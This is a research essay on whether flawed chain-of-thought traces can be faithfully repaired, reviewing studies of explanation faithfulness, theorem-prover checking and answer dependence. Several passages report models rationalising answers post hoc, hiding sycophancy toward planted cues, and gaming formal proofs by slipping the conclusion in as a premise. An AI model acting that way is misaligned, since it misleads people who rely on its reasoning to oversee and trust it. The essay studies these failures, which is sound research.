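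Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model had to predict something about a person from a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the altered question used another real record that differed in one or two details. The seventh contained moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

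Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Polishing the wording of that principle would only have misled readers further.

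Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations had more predictive benefit in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the difference was small. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with an outsider's. An outside author who can't see the original model's reasoning could therefore provide most of the benefit, presumably by giving sensible reasons that many models share. This is encouraging for outside editors, but it also means that an explanation can score well without its author knowing how the model reached its answer.

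In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to reasoning traces from three smaller models and found average gains of 29.8% to 38.4%. But when the altered question changed the model's answer, reading the trace lowered the observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. These cases best show which details the answer depended on. The traces seem to have helped mainly when the answer stayed the same.

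Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether naming influential words helps an observer predict a model's answers. They paired 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages with other questions about the same passages. For each first question, they found the most influential parts of the passage by altering it and seeing how the model's output changed. They then gave GPT-5-mini different explanations of the model's first answer and asked it to predict the model's answer to the second question. The table shows the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

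| Explanation shown to the observer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning trace written before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming one influential word was almost useless, and making the evidence read more smoothly added little. This weakens the case for SR-NLE, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Hong and Roth's second question could be about something else in the passage, so an influential word from the first question would often be irrelevant. SR-NLE also puts several words into a full explanation instead of naming just one.

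The large gains from reasoning traces need similar caution, because much of what helped the observer was information about the passage and the task. Llama's traces improved the observer's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but they also improved its predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. A repair that corrects a fact could raise simulatability in the same way, while adding no information about the model except that it tends to get that fact right.

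Evidence from inside the model has done no better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the studied model's behaviour. In some conditions, the predictor could also use one of three tools that translate or label a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. One tool's output explicitly described a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter behaviour.

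The predictor was not allowed to run the altered prompts, since that would have given it the answer, but an editor can run them. A complete investigation like the one that explained the randomNum error costs about $1 to $2. For now, it gives an editor better grounds for a revision than a list of important words does.

### Training a model to explain itself differently

Revising an explanation does not change the model, so the next explanation may have the same fault. Several research groups have instead trained models to produce more faithful explanations.

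Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model using repaired traces. They planted cues in questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and ran the model with and without the cue. Another model then used the trace from the cued question to try to predict the original model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its trace to make the cue's influence explicit. They allowed up to ten attempts and kept a rewrite only if it led to a correct prediction. Up to six rounds of training then made the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

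In one question, the model had to decide whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last doughnut after her husband had told her he was saving it. The user added that they thought the answer was no. The model answered no, though it would have answered yes without that comment. Before training, it noted the user's opinion in its trace but justified the answer by calling the offence minor. After training, it still answered no and was just as sycophantic, but a reader could now see this in the trace, where the model argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable and then said it would adjust its response to fit the user's view.

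Hase and Potts scored how well an observer could detect the influence of a cue with:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the observer catches, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. Training improved this score by about 35 points. On one dataset of logic problems, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%. The observer did no better than before when it saw only the answers, so the improvement came from the traces.

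The method did much less outside this setting. With more varied alterations to the questions, such as swapping "most" for "least", it improved predictions by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more consistent answers, not better traces. For cues that argued against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Training on planted cues did not help with the varied questions, and training on the varied questions did not help with planted cues. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, which is useful if a reader needs to know about that kind.

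*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns the word-insertion test into a training signal. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's view of Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit, the explanation should mention the word. If the model's answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The model receives a reward of 1 when its explanation follows this rule and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples contain an influential insertion and half do not. This closes the test's main loophole, because a model that mentioned every inserted word would earn no more than one that mentioned none.

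The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters and measured the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. They used phi-CCT, a simplified score from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025). Correlations rose from near zero to between 0.404 and 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a held-out dataset. A model trained only to predict whether an inserted word had changed its answer learned to make the predictions, but still left influential words out of its explanations.

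These scores share the weakness of string matching. The labels may also be outdated, because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential only once, before training, and the model's decisions may have shifted afterwards. They acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from answers moving towards the old labels instead of explanations becoming more accurate.

Training avoids one objection to repairs. Hase and Potts's trained model writes its trace before it answers a new question, so the trace is at least part of the input that produces the answer. But this applies only to new answers. If a developer trained a model to stop writing £6 where it should have written £8, its later traces would not show why it had once written £6 and still answered £2.

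Training a model on well-researched explanations is not enough either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompts. A different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well, so they found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings, whereas Mayne and colleagues did. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the full written explanations from their investigations. The resulting explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

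## The case for judging a repaired trace as an argument

A mathematical proof is valid if its steps are valid, even when its author settled on the result before finding the proof, as mathematicians often do. A repaired trace can be judged in the same way. An editor would offer the corrected pens trace as a reason to believe that the change is £2, and anyone could check that reason without access to the model. Because the editor would make no claim about how the model reached its answer, the text would not be a rationalization.

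Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) from how they defend it (the context of justification). Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies this distinction to banks that use AI to score loan applicants. He notes that intuition or bias may influence a judge's decision, but people expect the written judgment to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not a description of the judge's neurons firing. He thinks banks owe applicants a similar kind of explanation, because most people can't use the numerical weights that technical tools extract from a scoring model. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that when people ask a language model why it gave an answer, they want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a list of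 internal activations.

The comparison with judges is limited because a judge who can't find good reasons for a verdict can change it, while an editor making an answer-fixed repair has to keep the answer. For the repaired text to count as an argument, someone needs a way to find out whether the argument fails.

### Repairing an explanation with a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from premises written in formal logic. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, connected one called Isabelle/HOL to language models. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, starts with a premise p, a hypothesis h, and an explanation E made up of facts that should link the two. The explanation is valid when:

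p ∪ E ⊨ h

This means that h is true in every situation in which p and all the facts in E are true. In one example, the premise describes a smiling woman playing the violin in front of a turquoise background. The hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. The system works as follows:

1. A language model translates all three texts into logic. The explanation becomes the axiom ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)), or "anything that is a violin is an instrument". The premise becomes an assumption and the hypothesis becomes the goal.
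2. Isabelle looks for syntax errors in the translation, and the model has up to three rounds to correct them.
3. The model sketches an argument in English and turns it into formal proof steps. Here, the premise gives a woman playing a violin, and the axiom makes the violin an instrument.
4. Isabelle checks the steps. If they all pass, the system accepts the explanation.
5. If a step fails, the system finds the first failure and the facts involved, discards irrelevant facts, and has the model rewrite the explanation. The cycle then starts again, up to ten times.

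The hypothesis stays fixed throughout, as the answer does in an answer-fixed repair. The system corrected explanations from human-written datasets rather than a model's own trace, but an editor could use the same procedure on a model's trace.

Another example took two rewrites. The premise was that a woman in glasses is perusing a photo album, and the hypothesis was that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book, and it failed. The first rewrite stated separately that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. It also failed, because nothing connected perusing an album with being "with" it. The second rewrite added a rule that a woman perusing a photo album is with a book, and Isabelle accepted it. Few readers would have needed that rule, so an explanation that fails the test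 may only be missing something obvious.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor system, Faithful-Refiner. Faithful-Refiner analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it, gives the model more detailed feedback on failed steps, and checks whether the axioms contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. The table shows the percentage of explanations, out of 100 per dataset, that passed at the first check and after up to ten rounds.

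| Dataset | Facts per explanation | 2024 system, GPT-4 | 2024 system, DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 system, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 1 | 36 → 84 | 25 → 69 | 41 → 95 |
| QASC (science questions) | Usually 2 | 12 → 55 | 4 → 38 | 17 → 90 |
| WorldTree (science questions) | 1 to 16 | 2 → 37 | 3 → 31 | 7 → 73 |

These figures probably overstate how much the explanations improved. With DeepSeek-V3, 25% of the e-SNLI explanations passed the older system's check before any rewriting, and 41% passed the newer system's. The difference came from the translation into logic. Quan and colleagues had also found that low initial scores often resulted from syntax errors. When GPT-4 translated for the weaker Llama2-70b, the share of e-SNLI explanations that Llama2-70b successfully refined rose from 7% to 65%. Some of the human explanations were therefore fine as arguments but failed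 the check because the system hadn't translated them correctly.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

The prover treats every fact in the explanation as true. An editor can therefore make any hypothesis follow from any premise by adding the sentence "if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis". The rule about photo albums comes close to this, but is harmless because it is true. The prover would also accept a false rule, such as "any woman perusing a photo album is on holiday", and conclude that this woman is on holiday. A valid argument for a wrong answer must contain a false statement, which the prover can't detect.

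Quan and colleagues had people check the refined explanations for factual errors. They found none in e-SNLI or WorldTree, and errors in about 2% of the QASC explanations. One error was the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, although snakes are tetrapods. A few explanations, mostly in WorldTree, only repeated the premise and hypothesis. These results are encouraging, but the researchers built their multiple-choice hypotheses from the correct answers, so true supporting facts were available. Running the system on the wrong answers would show how often it generates false facts to support them.

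The success rate can also rise while the translations get worse. When the researchers removed the 2025 system's check on quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), DeepSeek-V3's final success rate rose from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% on QASC. But people who inspected samples of the translations found that quantifier errors had risen by 6 and 10 percentage points respectively. An unjustified "all" strengthens a premise, which makes the conclusion easier to prove.

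In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested models on wrong answers. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and had them write formal premises and proofs for the prover Lean 4. In one condition, they ran each problem twice, telling the model to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in the other. In either run, the model could report failure instead. If the model translates the premises accurately, at most one of these proofs should succeed. The models usually reported failure when given the wrong target. On one dataset, after the researchers excluded faulty problems, both proofs succeeded in no more than four cases for either model, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. On the other dataset, both succeeded on 3 to 11 of 100 problems, some of which were faulty.

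The same test would suit an editor who repairs traces. If the editor can produce an equally good argument for a different answer, the argument for the original answer shows very little.

Results were worse when Kim and colleagues split the task into two stages, with the model first settling on its premises and then having to prove the conclusion from them. GPT-5 added new premises during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed attempt at the proof. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself, which made the proof valid but worthless. Comparing the premises before and after reveals the addition, which is one reason to keep the original trace alongside the repaired one.

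DeepSeek-R1 rarely added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start. In one problem, it translated a premise about a place as if it were about an event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace contains the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but the model then used it. Comparing the two stages can't detect this mistranslation.

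Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check translations separately. Their program uses a hand-built English grammar to work out the possible meanings of a sentence, then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. "Every student read a book", for example, may mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one, and the program accepts either. If it can't complete the search, it abstains. Giving language models feedback from the program raised the share of faulty translations they repaired from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing them the closest acceptable meaning raised it to 62.6%. Checking translations makes it more likely that the prover checks what the editor wrote, but someone still has to find out whether the editor's claims are true.

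### Repair by agreement among traces

Many arguments are hard to translate into logic. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tried to repair reasoning by comparing several traces for the same problem. They first tested whether simply giving the model the correct answer improved its reasoning. An editor making an answer-fixed repair often has the correct answer too.

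They ran two tests on four models. In the first, the models looked for planted errors in the steps of mathematical solutions, with or without the correct final answer in the prompt. Including the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in the twelfth the gain was negligible. In the second, the models wrote their own reasoning, and ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures, scored it. With the answer supplied, scores rose for all four models on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, but ROSCOE was comparing the steps with the correct option, which the models had copied. On arithmetic problems, scores fell for all four models, by 0.003 to 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1.

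So knowing that Mia gets £2 change may not help an editor find the faulty multiplication. The results also give little evidence that seeing the answer makes the written reasoning much worse. They do not show whether the models worked backwards from the answer, because ROSCOE scores only the writing.

Ling and colleagues then built CRAFT, which samples five traces and removes the steps whose wording differs most from the others. It turns each trace into a graph, with steps as points and logical relations as links. It then merges the graphs, dropping weakly supported links, and a language model writes a new trace by following the merged graph. If four of five traces for the pens problem gave £8 and one gave £6, £8 would be more likely to survive.

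CRAFT was more accurate than twelve other methods in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-5.4-nano on olympiad mathematics problems, it got 63.2% right, compared with 44.1% for ordinary traces. CRAFT's traces also scored higher on all four ROSCOE measures that the researchers compared.

But CRAFT produces a new answer along with the new trace, which is why it can improve accuracy. The trace comes before that answer, so the objection that a repair comes too late to have caused the answer doesn't apply. The new trace also doesn't explain any of the five original answers. CRAFT therefore shows that better-organized reasoning can lead to better answers, not that an editor can find a good argument for an answer already given.

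Agreement between traces may also matter less than the term "consensus" suggests. When the researchers ran CRAFT on a single trace, with no others to compare it with, it kept most of its advantage over ordinary traces in six of the eight combinations. Much of that advantage seems to come from rewriting a trace step by step. The researchers also warn that several traces can share the same mistake, including a post-hoc rationalization, and that CRAFT would then reinforce it.

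### A sound argument and the model's next answer

The repaired pens trace would be just as sound if the model had guessed. It shows that £2 is the right change, but it is little evidence of what the model will do when Mia buys pencils instead. If the model remembered the answer from a similar problem, it may get the next one wrong, which would surprise a reader who took the repaired arithmetic as a sign of competence.

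The validity of a trace can be more informative before editing than after. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had GPT-5 solve school mathematics problems in a format that a program could check. The program looked for errors such as adding dollars to a number of objects, and for a connected path from the figures in the question to the answer. Answers were correct 87.2% of the time when the reasoning passed the more lenient version of this check, and 40.9% when it didn't. A user could rely on the check to decide which answers to trust. If an editor first rewrote every trace until it passed, the check would no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

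Sometimes a person needs to know how a decision was made. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's age, and the bank then writes a sound argument for rejection based on her income and debts. The argument may show that a fair lender could have refused her, but it hides the discrimination. Górski says one benefit of technical explanations is that they can provide evidence of age discrimination for later legal proceedings. He wants the legal right to an explanation to cover both a technical account and a justification, so his position doesn't support replacing the technical account with a justification.

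### When "faithful" means "valid"

Some of the disagreement about repairs comes from the word "faithful". Perrier says a trace that passes his kind of check has a certificate of "computational faithfulness". But the check applies to the text, so the repaired pens trace could pass it even though the model never used the £8. Levy and colleagues cite Perrier's work only for the point that a trace can read as a valid proof.

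*Breaking the Chain* (2026) defines a basic faithfulness score as the share of cases in which:

C(m) = y

Here m is the intermediate result the model states, C computes the decision that m implies, and y is the decision the model gives. In the original pens trace, a cost of £6 implies £4 change, but the model answered £2, so the trace fails. Changing £6 to £8 makes it pass, although the model hasn't changed. *Breaking the Chain* acknowledges that such agreement doesn't show that the model relied on m, and uses a stricter score that also requires agreement after researchers alter m.

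*SIFT* (2026) instead defines faithfulness as a function φ*(M, x, c) of a model M, a question x and a trace c. It equals 1 if the computation that the trace describes causally produced the answer, and 0 otherwise. The definition of validity, p ∪ E ⊨ h, doesn't include the model. If two models give the same trace and answer to the same question, their arguments are either both valid or both invalid, but one model may have followed the trace while the other ignored it.

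Researchers also use "faithful" for accurate translation. Kim and colleagues call formal premises faithful if they preserve the meaning of the English. Quan and colleagues measure faithfulness in the 2025 system by turning the logic back into English and comparing it with the original sentences. ROSCOE's faithfulness score, which Ling and colleagues report for CRAFT, measures how well the steps match the text of the problem. An edit could improve faithfulness in any of these senses without making the trace a more accurate description of the model's process.

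"Justification" is ambiguous too. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses it for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached the decision. But in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), a good justification must accurately reflect the model's reasoning. A reader familiar with that usage could mistake a repaired trace labelled "justification" for a report of the model's reasoning.

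### Labelling the repair and keeping the original

A plain description avoids this ambiguity. An editor could put a note above the repaired pens trace:

> This is an argument for the answer £2. An editor changed it after the model had answered. The model originally wrote "4 × £2 = £6".

In the note, the editor withdraws the false claim that the model answered from the corrected text and preserves the original wording as evidence. This answers the main objection to repairs, provided that the editor makes no other claim about the model.

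*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) suggests the word "exoplanation" for the explanations that models write about their own outputs. A model produces an exoplanation in another run, and if that run has no access to information about how the model produced the first output, the exoplanation can't be a report of that process. The word is clumsy, but it would warn readers not to expect such a report and would leave open whether the text is a good argument.

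A label is easily lost, though. An edited trace can contain exactly the same words as an unedited one, so once somebody copies the text without its label, readers can't tell from the text that it was edited, as with the regenerated reasons in Magistrali and Shani's simulation. Marking individual changes also becomes impractical when an editor rewrites everything, as in the mental-health training data by Xiao and colleagues. The editor would then have to store the complete original with the new version.

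An honest label does not make an argument good. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces the distinction between explanation and justification to XPLAIN, a 1983 system that justified its recommendations from background knowledge, and warns that justifications can also deceive. Its example is a system that cites the input of the country's best physicians, which may persuade people to adopt the system without telling them when it fails. An editor should therefore also mark any premises they added and state whether anyone has checked them, though readers may ignore these notes.

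Some repairs will fail. Even the 2025 refiner, working with DeepSeek-V3, left 27% of the WorldTree explanations unproved after ten rounds. If an editor can't make the argument work without assuming the conclusion or adding something false, the honest course is to leave the original trace unchanged and report that the repair failed, so the reader knows the answer still lacks support.

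## Did the answer depend on the flawed step?

At least three histories fit the original pens trace, and changing its £6 to £8 has a different effect on its faithfulness in each.

The model may have worked out internally that four packs cost £8, written £6 by mistake, and still subtracted £8 from £10. In that case, changing the £6 to £8 brings the trace closer to the computation, because £8 is the number the model used.

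Two errors may instead have cancelled out. In that case, the model took the £6 from its own text, subtracted it from £10, and got £2 when it should have got £4. A reader of the original can see that the subtraction is wrong, but after the repair it looks fine, and nobody can tell from the text how the model got £2.

Or the model may have arrived at £2 before it wrote anything, perhaps because its training data included a nearly identical problem. In that case, neither £6 nor £8 affected the answer, and the repair replaces one unused step with another.

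There is some evidence for slips in writing. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a model sums with three-digit numbers and trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes could recover the correct sum even when the model wrote a wrong one. But a model doesn't necessarily use a number that a probe can find. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to find the carried digits in longer additions, then tried to change them by copying in activity from a matched problem with the opposite carry. In 64 test problems, this never produced the complete answer that the new carry implied.

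*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of two errors that cancel out. For an item bought for $40 and sold for $55, the trace calculates the profit as 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct $15. An editor who fixed the subtraction would also have to delete the adjustment, which is the only sign of how the trace got from 10 to 15. A flawed step can also lead to the correct answer by coincidence. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which leaves the correct 1/4.

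### Cutting a trace short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the tests that most later work on this question has adapted. They collected 100 traces from an assistant model with 175 billion parameters for each question in eight multiple-choice sets.

Their early answering test truncates a trace after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asks the model for its answer at every point. If the model already gives the answer it gave after the complete trace, the remaining sentences did not change it. Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the fraction of the trace that the model had seen, and summarized the plot by the area over the curve (AOC). If m(x) is the share of matching answers after a fraction x of the trace, then:

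AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx

A score of 0 means that the trace never changed the answer. Higher scores mean that the answer depended on more of the trace. Here is a calculation with invented counts for 100 traces of three sentences each:

| Sentences the model sees | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with the same answer as the full trace | 40 | 50 | 80 | 100 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives three strips, each a third of the total width, with average heights of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. The area under the curve is (0.45 + 0.65 + 0.90) ÷ 3 = 0.67, so the AOC is 0.33. Lanham and colleagues calculated a score for each trace length and weighted it by how common that length was. If 60% of the invented traces had three sentences and 40% were longer, with an AOC of 0.20, the overall score would be 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.28.

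In the other test, a second model adds an error to one sentence of the trace, and the original model continues from there and answers. In one example, the answer plainly depended on the altered step. In the question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

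The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Correct without trace | Correct with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
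| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The trace changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on OpenBookQA and ARC Easy. On LogiQA the trace often changed the answer, but the model was about as accurate without it.

Applied to the pens trace, the two tests would separate some histories better than others:

| History | Answer if the trace stops before the multiplication | Answer if £6 becomes £5 |
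|---|---|---|
| Slip in writing | Uncertain | £2 |
| Two cancelling errors | Uncertain | Probably not £2 |
| Answer settled in advance | £2 | £2 |

If the answer changed when the tester wrote £5, that would suggest cancelling errors. If it stayed at £2, the model could have made a slip in writing or settled on the answer in advance. An early answer of £2 wouldn't show which, because a model that can do the sum without writing it out might give £2 early in either case. Both tests also give the model text it did not write, which may itself affect what it does.

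### What an early answer leaves open

Early answering shows that a model did not need to write a step to get its answer. Lanham and colleagues explicitly reject the further inference that the step must misdescribe how the model got there. Someone might work out 4 × £2 and then £10 − £8 in their head and write both lines down afterwards. Those lines would be a true account of their reasoning, even though they could have answered before writing them. A model might do the same.

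An early answer can also match the later one by luck. On a question with five options, a random guess will match about a fifth of the time.

A model that gives the correct answer early in a trace may also give a different one later. Dalton collected 231 addition traces from three training stages of an open model, Olmo-3-7B. Dalton cut each trace at successive points and asked all three versions of the model for the sum at each point. Among traces that ended in the right answer, the models could often give the sum before any reasoning. Their accuracy then fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Dalton suggests that unfinished reasoning may draw the model towards a partial result, such as the sum of one column. Similarly, a model that would have answered £2 at first might answer £6 if someone stopped it just after "4 × £2 = £6".

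Dalton therefore counted a model as committed only from the point after which all its answers were correct. Halfway through the trace, for every combination of writer and reader, at most 18.8% of cases had reached that point. Four-fifths of the way through, the figure was still at most 44.4%.

In other settings, models settle on an answer sooner. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering. The models usually moved sharply from shifting guesses to a stable answer, often within one step. The steps after this boundary didn't change the answer's probability. Stopping the model at the boundary shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance. So if a flawed step comes after the boundary, the answer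 probably didn't depend on it.

### Reading the answer before the trace

Researchers can use probes to check whether a model has settled on an answer without interrupting it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did this with five small instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not specially trained to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement about sport was plausible.

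For each task, the researchers took the model's internal activity at the last token before the trace. They averaged it over 500 training questions, separately for those that the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The probe scores a new question by how closely the activity points in the direction w. The researchers measured its success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" question higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and on judgements of social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Traces helped most on logical deduction, where they raised Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% correct to 89.6%. The models seem to have worked out much of the answer to those questions while writing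 the trace.

A probe might detect something that correlates with the answer without affecting it, so the researchers also added multiples of w to the model's activity while it wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size in every combination of model and task. The comparison is necessary because the random direction flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if it reduced the model to guessing between two options. In one case, a model that had correctly rejected a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi accepted it after steering, and wrote that Messi "is a basketball player". In other cases, the written premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed.

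The steering also acted on the tokens in which the model stated its answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. On a reasoning model, the steering rarely changed the answer. Steering was more effective in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), where reasoning models decided whether to call an external tool. It flipped 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often justified the new decision.

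An answer may still depend on the text even when a probe can predict it in advance. Cox and colleagues replaced some traces with an ellipsis and others with reasoning that led to the wrong answer. The models could usually reach the same answer without a trace, since the ellipsis flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But the misleading reasoning flipped more than half of every model's answers on the anachronisms task, even though probes could predict those answers almost perfectly. Similarly, a model that had provisionally settled on £2 could have changed its answer if the text had contained a strong enough argument for £4.

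Answers to arithmetic questions may be fixed in advance less often than answers on the topics in these tests. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar steering experiment on three families of models, in which the models reasoned towards a predetermined answer less often on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

### Steps that matter and steps that decorate

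An editor usually wants to know whether a single step mattered. Adding a mistake to that step can miss its role if other steps support the same answer. Suppose the pens trace ended with a check: "4 packs at £2 cost £8, and £10 − £8 = £2." If the earlier lines already gave £2, a mistake in the check would not change the answer, although the check might have corrected the answer if those lines had been wrong.

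Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice. They slightly alter the numbers in the step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. After the step, they ask for an answer immediately and record the probability of y*, the answer the model gave after its full trace. With C for the earlier steps, s for the step, and C′ and s′ for the altered versions:

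necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

true-thinking score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose, using invented figures, that altering the check on the pens lowers the probability of £2 from 0.97 to 0.95 when the earlier lines are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.20 when they are not. Necessity is then 0.02, sufficiency is 0.50, and the score is 0.26. Testing necessity alone would have made the check look useless. The score ignores the direction of each effect, so a step that pushed the model away from its answer also counts as one the model used.

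Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare in a smaller model's traces on harder competition problems, where only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Models kept most of their accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of their steps was removed, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Traces contained a mix of both kinds of step, so whether a model used the whole trace is often the wrong question.

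The score probably underrates early steps, because the model has to answer straight after the step being tested, and a step may matter only because a later one builds on it. Dalton found signs of this by preventing Olmo from attending to one step at a time and measuring how far its later predictions moved. In the fully trained version, the average shift was 1.424 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) for the next step, but only 0.022 for steps at least eleven places later. Direct effects on the final answer were concentrated in the last fifth of the trace. The faulty multiplication in the pens trace comes immediately before the line that gives the change, so a low score there would be stronger evidence that the answer didn't depend on the step than a low score at the start of a long proof.

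### How the model and the question affect dependence

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers models gave before and after writing a trace. The questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests, short mysteries and graduate-level science. Distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's traces, changed their answers in 65% of cases. Instruction-tuned models did so in 25%, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%. More of the changes were corrections in the reinforcement-learning group than in the instruction-tuned group. An editor therefore has to know what kind of model wrote a trace before guessing whether a step in it mattered.

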